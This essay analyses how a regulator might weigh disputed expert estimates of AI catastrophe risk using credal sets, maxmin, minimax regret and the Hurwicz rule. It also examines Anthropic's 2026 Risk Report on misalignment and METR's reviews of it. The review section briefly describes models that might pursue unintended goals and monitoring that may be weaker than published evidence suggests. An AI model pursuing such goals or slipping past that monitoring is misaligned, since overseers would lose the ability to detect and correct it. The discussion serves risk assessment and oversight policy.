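| 1.01 | 35% | 39% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 6.4% | 26.5% |

The outer columns are Jones's. The middle column applies his formula to a smaller gain, the ten-year rise in life expectancy that forecasters expect under rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. In the model, halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

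Health has such a large effect because longer lives and extinction are measured in the same units. A second car adds little for someone who already has one, but another decade of life is worth about as much as any other decade. If AI halves the death rate, even a regulator who uses the convex hull, with its upper endpoint of 25%, should let AI go ahead. If AI only makes people richer and γ is 2, she should stop it under both the hull and linear pooling. With a ten-year health gain, only the hull still supports a ban. So disagreement about AI's benefits, like disagreement about its risks, can reverse the verdict.

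Even when the distant future gets more weight, the cutoff still depends heavily on how AI affects health. Jones considers an extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite. With γ at 2 and very little discounting, the cutoff is 3.1% if AI has no effect on health and 91% if it halves the death rate.

In a simpler model from the same paper, the verdict can change abruptly with the upper endpoint. Society chooses how many years to run an AI that brings 10% growth and a constant annual risk of extinction. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption and the annual risk is 1%, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the best choice is not to start. A maxmin regulator whose set runs from 1% to 2% a year would therefore never start.

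### Limits on tolerable risk

Safety regulators sometimes require action whenever a risk exceeds a set limit, without weighing the costs against the benefits. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, notes that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. It doesn't name the frameworks or give their limits, so we can conclude only that those limits are no higher than 10%.

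The study's catastrophes can be far smaller than human extinction, and the limit for extinction should be much stricter. Suppose the limit for a million deaths is a 10% chance, and that the limit is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. The limit for eight billion deaths would then be about one in 80,000. Every construction in the first table exceeds that, as does every expert's estimate except the one in a million. The limit could scale differently, but if it were anywhere near this level, the regulator would have to act whichever construction she used, and would still need to decide how much to do.

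### Minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule

Maxmin ignores the low estimates, but other rules for credal sets use them. *Minimax regret* extends Savage's group rule to every probability in the set and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall.

Suppose her set runs from a to b and t lies between them. If she refuses the precaution and the probability p is above t, she loses the net saving, rpL − c, which equals rL(p − t). If she takes it and p is below t, she wastes rL(t − p). The largest regrets are therefore:

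- from refusing: rL(b − t)
- from taking: rL(t − a)

She takes the precaution when b − t is greater than t − a, which means when

(a + b)/2 > t.

The midpoint of the set has replaced its upper endpoint. (If t lies outside the set, one option is best throughout, and the same test picks it.)

The Hurwicz rule values an option at a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility, with weight α on the lowest. Both options do worst at the highest probability, b, and best at the lowest, a. The decision-maker therefore values each option as if the probability were αb + (1 − α)a, and takes the precaution when this exceeds the threshold t. Setting α = 1 gives maxmin, and in this decision α = 1/2 gives the same verdict as minimax regret.

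The table shows the probability that each rule compares with t:

| Set | Range | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz, α = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.0001% to 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Highest expert dropped | 0.0001% to 3% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Contamination, any alternative | 0.38% to 5.4% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Relative entropy | 0% to 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Medium confidence level | 0.1% to 3% | 3% | 1.6% | 0.97% |

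Changing from maxmin to minimax regret reverses only one of the verdicts at the three break-even probabilities, the one for contamination at t = 5%. With the hull, the regulator still takes the precaution that breaks even at 10%, because her regret could reach 75 units if she wrongly refuses it but only 50 if she wrongly takes it. Under the Hurwicz rule, she would refuse that precaution only if α were below 40%, and the one that breaks even at 1% only if α were below 4%.

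Under minimax regret, low estimates also affect the verdict. At t = 2%, the rule recommends the precaution for a set from 2.9% to 3%, but not for a set from 0.0001% to 3%, whose midpoint is 1.5%. But once the lowest estimate is close to zero, making it a thousand times smaller hardly changes the midpoint. No matter how low their estimates are, sceptics can't bring the midpoint below half the highest estimate.

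The rule can also be more cautious than averaging, as in a study of climate policy. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) combined published assumptions about the economy, the climate and the damage from warming into 100 models. They found the best emissions path for each model, then calculated how badly each path would do if one of the other models were true. The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the path chosen by giving every model equal weight.

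The difference arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The panel's estimates have a similar asymmetry. The hull's midpoint of 12.5% is more than twice the linear average of 5.7%, because the one high estimate affects the midpoint as much as all the low ones together. So at t = 10%, the precaution is justified under minimax regret but not under linear pooling.

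Rennels and colleagues also tried minimising the average regret across models, and the resulting path still reached net-zero emissions in 2050. This suggests that their result doesn't depend on one extreme model. The panel's result would fail the same check at t = 10%. Refusing would cause regret only under the 25% estimate, so its average regret is 15 units, compared with about 36 for taking the precaution.

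### When the precaution carries its own risk

The comparison so far assumes that the precaution has a known cost and can only reduce the chance of catastrophe. But delaying AI might also expose people to other dangers for longer. Jones notes Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's suggestion that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. If so, speeding up growth could be safer because it would shorten the dangerous period.

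Let d be the extra probability of catastrophe that a delay brings, from a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop, for example. If the two catastrophes are equally bad and their overlap is small enough to ignore, the expected utilities are:

- without the delay: −pL
- with the delay: −c − (1 − r)pL − dL

Suppose the regulator allows every combination of p and d, with upper endpoints b and D. Maxmin then recommends the delay when rb − D > c/L, or

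b > t + D/r.

If the delay halves the risk from AI, each percentage point of possible risk from delay (D) raises the break-even probability by two points. For the panel's hull, a delay that costs 25 units is no longer worthwhile once D reaches 10%.

A wider set can now count against precaution. Suppose the regulator's best estimates are an 8% risk from AI and a 0.5% risk from delay. The loss is 1,000 units, and the delay costs 25 and halves the risk from AI. Since she distrusts both estimates, she adds the same margin for error to each:

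| Margin | Upper endpoints, AI and delay | Lowest expected utility without delay | Lowest expected utility with delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% and 0.5% | −80 | −70 | Delay |
| 2 points | 10% and 2.5% | −100 | −100 | Tie |
| 5 points | 13% and 5.5% | −130 | −145 | No delay |

Each extra point adds a loss of 10 units if she does nothing and 15 if she delays, because delaying leaves her with half the extra risk from AI and all the extra risk from the delay. Ignorance favours delay only if the risk from AI is uncertain enough to outweigh this disadvantage. If the delay halves the risk from AI, the margin for AI has to be more than twice the margin for delay.

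The verdict also depends on whether the set keeps each expert's two answers together. Suppose the expert who puts the risk from AI at one in a million gives a delay risk of 12%, and the other four, including the one who puts the risk from AI at 25%, give a delay risk of zero. If the regulator keeps only a separate range for each risk, she must consider a 25% risk from AI together with a 12% delay risk, a combination no expert believes. The lowest expected utility is then −250 without the delay and −270 with it, so she refuses the delay. If she uses the hull of the experts' pairs of answers instead, the lowest expected utility with the delay is −150, and she accepts it.

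Real experts might not divide so neatly. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for other dangers too, so some of those who fear AI most may also see the largest dangers in going without its help. Their estimates would bring the set closer to the one with every combination.

Judging by published medians, a delay usually adds little risk. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100, which is about 0.5% over a ten-year delay at a constant annual rate. If AI would have halved that danger, the delay adds about 0.26 percentage points. Counting such a war as equally bad as the AI catastrophe then raises a break-even probability of 5% to about 5.5%. In the first table, this increase reverses only the verdict for contamination with an endpoint of 5.4%.

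Estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel suggest the same conclusion. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. Under slow progress, the median for AI alone was 2%, and experts typically attributed about 30% of the total to AI, which suggests a total of roughly 7%. That estimate is crude because it divides one median by another, and slow progress is not the same as a delay imposed by governments. To judge a particular delay, the regulator would have to ask each expert for both risks under that policy.

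## Value judgments in the width of the set and who makes them

Whoever builds the set can often decide whether the regulator takes the precaution. Raising ε from 4% to 5% can change the decision, and no evidence favours either number. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can avoid making such choices by leaving every value judgment to the people they advise.

### Inductive risk

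*Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (Roussos 2020) uses a pregnancy test to introduce the problem. Any test makes some mistakes, so its designer has to balance missed pregnancies against false alarms. The right balance depends on how bad an undetected pregnancy is compared with the anxiety of a false alarm, which the designer can't learn from laboratory data.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists in general are in the designer's position. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts or rejects one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to judgments that scientists make before they reach a conclusion, such as whether an ambiguous slide of rat tissue shows a tumour.

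The regulator faced inductive risk when she considered excluding the panel's highest estimate. With a loss of 1,000 units, the cut-off for excluding it was a 1-in-11 chance that the expert who gave 25% is right. With a loss of 500 units, the cut-off would be almost 1 in 3. The size of the loss therefore changes the standard that the same evidence about the expert has to meet.

Roussos explains that Douglas limits how values may influence belief. They may play an *indirect* role, determining how much uncertainty is acceptable, but not a *direct* role, counting as reasons to believe something. A regulator gives her values an indirect role if she wants stronger grounds for dropping a high estimate because a catastrophe would be so bad. She would give them a direct role if she lowered the estimate because the restriction would be unpopular.

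### Jeffrey's reply and what a set does to it

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. One finding may inform many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance would suit them all. On this view, an expert can tell the regulator that the risk is 3% without knowing what the precaution costs, and the regulator can compare 3% with her break-even probability.

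Rudner had anticipated this suggestion. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right degree of confidence, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough to accept that hypothesis. Jeffrey's supporters can reply that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. That seems right for an expert who reports her own opinion, but it helps much less when an analyst reports for a panel. To combine the five experts' probabilities into one, the analyst has to choose between averages that differ by a factor of 27.

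An analyst who reports a credal set makes a value judgment when she decides how wide the set should be. She no longer has to pick a single number, which seems to restore Jeffrey's division of labour, but she still has to decide where the set ends. If she reports a range from 0.1% to 3%, she is treating 25% as something the regulator can safely ignore. A wider range is more likely to contain the right answer but gives the regulator less information. Hill points out that anyone who reports an interval faces this trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and that settling it may involve value judgments about the decision at hand.

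The IPCC makes such a judgment in its climate projections. According to Roussos, the IPCC takes the range that covers the middle 90% of climate models' results for, say, the global temperature in 2100. It then calls the range only "likely", meaning at least 66% probable, in case the models have all missed something. The models' known gaps are good evidence for some reduction in the probability, but they don't imply 66% in particular. Roussos would prefer the IPCC to call the range "very likely" with medium confidence and "likely" with high confidence, so that readers can see the judgment.

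### The choices and who makes them

The regulator makes few of the choices herself, and evidence settles only some of them:

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What evidence can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | Whoever writes the question | Whether respondents understood it, but not which harms matter |
| Who is invited | The organisers, sometimes with the policy maker | Whether a panel represents a given group, but not which group to ask |
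| Treatment of zeros | The analyst | Most of it, if somebody asks respondents what they meant |
| Scale | The analyst | Why the experts disagree, but rarely which scale is more accurate for rare events |
| Reference and radius | The analyst | The reference in part, the radius hardly at all |
| Exclusions | The analyst or the panel's facilitator | Whether an expert made a mistake, but not how sure to be before dropping her |
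| Stakes level | The policy maker | Nothing, because it is openly a value judgment |

Defining the event involves more than deciding whether a permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that nobody can list all the catastrophes AI might cause. Regulators assessing a new drug may not know how often it damages the liver, but they know what liver damage is, whereas some harms from AI may be ones no one has thought of. A question that names particular harms leaves these out, and the answers can't show how much risk it missed.

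The first experts invited to a panel influence its question as well as its answers. According to Roussos, policy makers usually convene a panel of perhaps 4 to 20 people. They define the problem, identify a field and approach a few candidates, who then help refine the question and suggest more experts. If the first candidates all come from one side of the AI debate, the rest of the panel probably will too, so the choice of those candidates could decide the panel's conclusion.

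Estimates of 0% are the easiest case because the analyst can ask the expert whether 0% meant "impossible" or "too small to bother with". Usually nobody asked, so the analyst has to guess, and that guess is more a matter of convenience than of values.

Whether to average the experts' probabilities or their log-odds is partly a factual question, because it depends on why the experts disagree. When the analyst doesn't know why, she has to decide which mistake would be worse. Averaging log-odds gives a lower figure, so it risks too little precaution, while averaging probabilities risks too much.

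Rules for weighting or excluding experts involve a similar value judgment. Someone who always predicts that London will have no snowstorm is nearly always right, so she scores well if we count correct predictions. If we count only the storms that were predicted, a forecaster who predicts one every day gets a perfect score. Roussos, drawing on work by the philosopher Boris Babic, argues that even treating missed storms and false alarms alike is a judgment about how bad each error is. He thinks the policy maker should make this judgment on behalf of the public, not from her own preferences. Otherwise a statistician will make it, probably without noticing.

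### Whether a confidence ranking keeps values out

Hill thinks experts can avoid these value judgments by reporting a confidence ranking instead of a single set. In his view, the ranking expresses only belief, and the policy maker's values appear in the cautiousness coefficient.

His case against using a single set with maxmin is persuasive. Suppose one analyst reports a range from 0.1% to 3% and another reports 0.0001% to 25%. They may disagree about AI, or they may agree and differ only in caution, and nobody can tell which from the ranges alone. Confidence rankings make the difference visible, because analysts who differ only in caution have the same ranking but use different levels of it.

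The experts also have less to decide. An expert can say she is surer that the risk is below 25% than that it is below 3% without deciding whether she is sure enough of either, so she doesn't face Rudner's question about sufficient evidence. This applies Jeffrey's division of labour to confidence instead of probability, and it seems to work for a single expert who describes her own beliefs.

It works less well when an analyst assembles the ranking, because analysts may divide it into levels differently. One might end the medium-confidence set at 3% and another at 6%. If a precaution breaks even at a 5% probability of catastrophe, a regulator who has already decided to act on medium confidence would refuse it with the first set and take it with the second. She can avoid being misled by checking where each set ends, but that also lets her choose the level that gives the answer she wants. Hill's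 urn scale would help fix what "medium" means if experts could place arguments about AI on it.

Values enter through the decision rule as well as the coefficient. Roussos, who supports Hill's approach, discusses the complaint that it has too many "levers" for caution. He concedes that the decision rule and the coefficient jointly express a person's attitude to uncertainty, and says he doesn't know how to translate a setting of one into a setting of the other. For example, two regulators might both refuse a precaution that breaks even at a 10% probability of catastrophe, one because she applies maxmin to the medium-confidence set, and the other because she applies the Hurwicz rule to the widest set, with a weight of 30% on the worst case. They would disagree about other precautions, such as one that breaks even at 5%.

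So Hill's claim is right about what a ranking can express, but too strong about the rankings a regulator is likely to receive, because an assembled ranking also reflects who was on the panel and how the analyst merged their views.

### Choosing a set to reach a verdict

An analyst who knows the break-even probability can work backwards from the verdict she wants. These are pairs of upper endpoints for the five invented experts, and a regulator facing a break-even probability of 5% would act differently on the two members of each pair:

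| Method | Version that supports the precaution | Version that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination around the median | ε of 5%: 5.4% | ε of 4%: 4.4% |
| Relative entropy around the median, radius 0.05 | Reversed direction: 6.3% | Usual direction: 3.7% |
| 80th percentile | Interpolated in percentage points: 7.4% | Interpolated in log-odds: 4.7% |
| Average with weights capped at 30% | Of probabilities: 8.5% | Of log-odds: 2.4% |
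| Hull without the estimate furthest from the average | Distance in log-odds: 25% | Distance in percentage points: 3% |

People have given respectable reasons for nearly all of these choices, so the analyst can get the result she wants without lying. She may not even notice that she is choosing it, since a technical argument tends to look better when it leads to a conclusion one already likes. Her values then play what Douglas calls a direct role, while appearing to play an indirect one.

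Neither scale consistently favours precaution. Using log-odds lowers the percentile and the capped average, but raises the endpoint when the analyst drops an outlier. Requiring her to use one scale throughout would therefore remove some of her freedom to steer the result towards the verdict she prefers, whichever it is.

Choosing the experts is an even easier way to influence the result. An analyst who wants the restriction can invite one more expert, who puts the risk at 40%. If the restriction halves the risk of a 1,000-unit loss, a regulator who applies maxmin to the hull will then pay up to 200 units for it instead of 125.

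An analyst who opposes the restriction can also invite one more person, who thinks it would raise the risk by a tenth because a less careful developer would take the lead. If the regulator combines that view with the 25% estimate, her lowest expected utility is −275 with the restriction, even if it costs nothing, and −250 without it, so she rejects it.

Roussos notes that politicians who don't want to act may play up uncertainty, and that people who profit from harmful activities have manufactured it to avoid regulation. Under maxmin this tactic backfires when the uncertainty is about the danger, because a wider range has a higher upper endpoint. An opponent of the restriction does better to stress doubts about whether it would work, and a supporter to stress doubts about the danger and treat the restriction's effect as known. The regulator should be suspicious of an analyst on either side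 who gives a wide range to only one of the two quantities.

### Anthropic's risk finding and METR's review

For the newest AI systems, the developer controls the evidence as well as many of the choices. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's own models. Anthropic defined the threat models and the terms, updated two of its thresholds after the previous report, and decided what to leave out of the public version. It also had its own model Claude review the assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

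Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A regulator can't compare "low" with a break-even probability. Many of the supporting claims use similar words, such as "somewhat unlikely", which could mean 10% to one reader and 40% to another.

Three staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the finding in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They guessed that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods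 would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In Hill's terms, METR and Anthropic roughly agree on the innermost set, but METR's wider sets would extend to much higher probabilities. A decision about catastrophe depends on the wider sets, so a regulator would need to know more than that both parties consider the risk "low". If she built a set from the public version alone, she would probably also place its upper endpoint lower than the reviewers would after reading the withheld examples.

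Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. But they worked only from the company's internal report, so Anthropic had still selected the evidence they saw. METR had been in a similar position in March. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted the conclusion about an earlier model but found parts of the supporting argument weak.

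Secrecy played a larger part in November, when METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, but also a value judgment that weighs the danger of a faster race against the public's ability to check the finding.

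One detail from the August report resembles the choice between an ε of 4% and 5%. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

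The public statement was accurate as a best guess, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a range would have shown readers that the factor might already be above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

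Reviewers now have stronger rights. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access as its own risk team, and it can't veto their published analysis. In the November assessment, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

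Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that an accountant with such ties couldn't audit a company, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a substitute for a public inspector. They don't show that METR's findings are too favourable, and its criticisms of the August report are some evidence that they aren't. An evaluator could also be biased towards high estimates, since people who look for dangers for a living may find them easier to believe. The regulator can't check for either bias while the evidence is secret.

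### What each remedy prevents

If the analyst publishes her method before she sees the estimates, she can't adjust ε or the scale to suit them. But many experts' views are already public, so an analyst who picks five people by name knows roughly what the set will be. She should instead specify a population of experts and draw from it at random. It also helps if another team calculates the break-even probability and keeps it from her until she has finished, so that she can't tailor the set to it.

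A strict ban on later changes would be a mistake. When the Livermore laboratory questioned its earthquake experts again, it corrected a fault in its method. An analyst who finds such a fault should fix it and publish the results from before and after the fix.

Carpenter and colleagues propose separating the people who gather estimates from those who decide. One group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, insurance underwriters would estimate each scenario's probability and cost, and decision makers would combine the results. Carpenter and colleagues argue that keeping the scenario writers and underwriters independent is valuable, and that the process can temper both overreaction and complacency.

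A regulator could have one group define an AI catastrophe and another estimate its probability, so that no one can change the event to get the probability they want. A US government programme for terrorism insurance already does something similar. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The programme specified the time, the wind and the amount of explosive, so an insurer couldn't lower its estimate by assuming a smaller bomb.

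Separating the regulator from the people who gather the estimates stops her from adjusting the set to support a verdict she has already chosen. It doesn't make those people neutral, and it conflicts with Roussos's advice that the policy maker should decide how bad each kind of error is, unless she states her judgment before the work starts and then stays out of it. Formal separation also does little if one side controls the other's access or funding, which is Gyges's complaint about METR.

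Publishing everyone's raw answers, including the zeros and the highest estimates, exposes most of the technical choices and lets anyone recalculate the set on another scale or put back an excluded expert. It doesn't reveal who was never asked, so the organisers should also publish how they chose people and how many declined. They also need to keep each person's answers together so that readers can build the hull. Whether to publish names is harder to decide, because anonymity protects experts who exaggerate as well as those whose employers would dislike their answers.

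Raw answers are also less useful when readers can't see what the experts relied on. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to depend on opaque judgment. She says that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If ten experts all answer 3% after reading redacted evidence, outsiders can't check the reasons for that number, even though they can check the arithmetic.

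*Reporting where the verdict flips.* Instead of defending one ε or radius, the analyst can report how large it must be before the regulator should act. Starting from the panel's median of 0.4%, these are the values:

| Break-even probability | ε, any alternative | Radius of relative entropy | Weight on 25%, with the rest on 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.003 | 2.4% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 0.081 | 19% |
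| 10% | 9.6% | 0.23 | 39% |

This removes the incentive to choose an ε just above or below the critical value. The last column is the most useful, because people can argue about it without knowing the theory. Someone who gives the expert who estimated 25% a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise trusts the median, should take the precaution that breaks even at 1% and refuse the other two.

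The analyst can still influence the result through her choice of starting point. If she starts from the panel's linear average of 5.7%, a precaution that breaks even at 5% needs no margin, so she should report results for several starting points. The regulator's values also affect the result. If the regulator counts the catastrophe as twice as bad, the break-even probability falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the weight on the 25% expert needed to reach it falls from 19% to about 9%.
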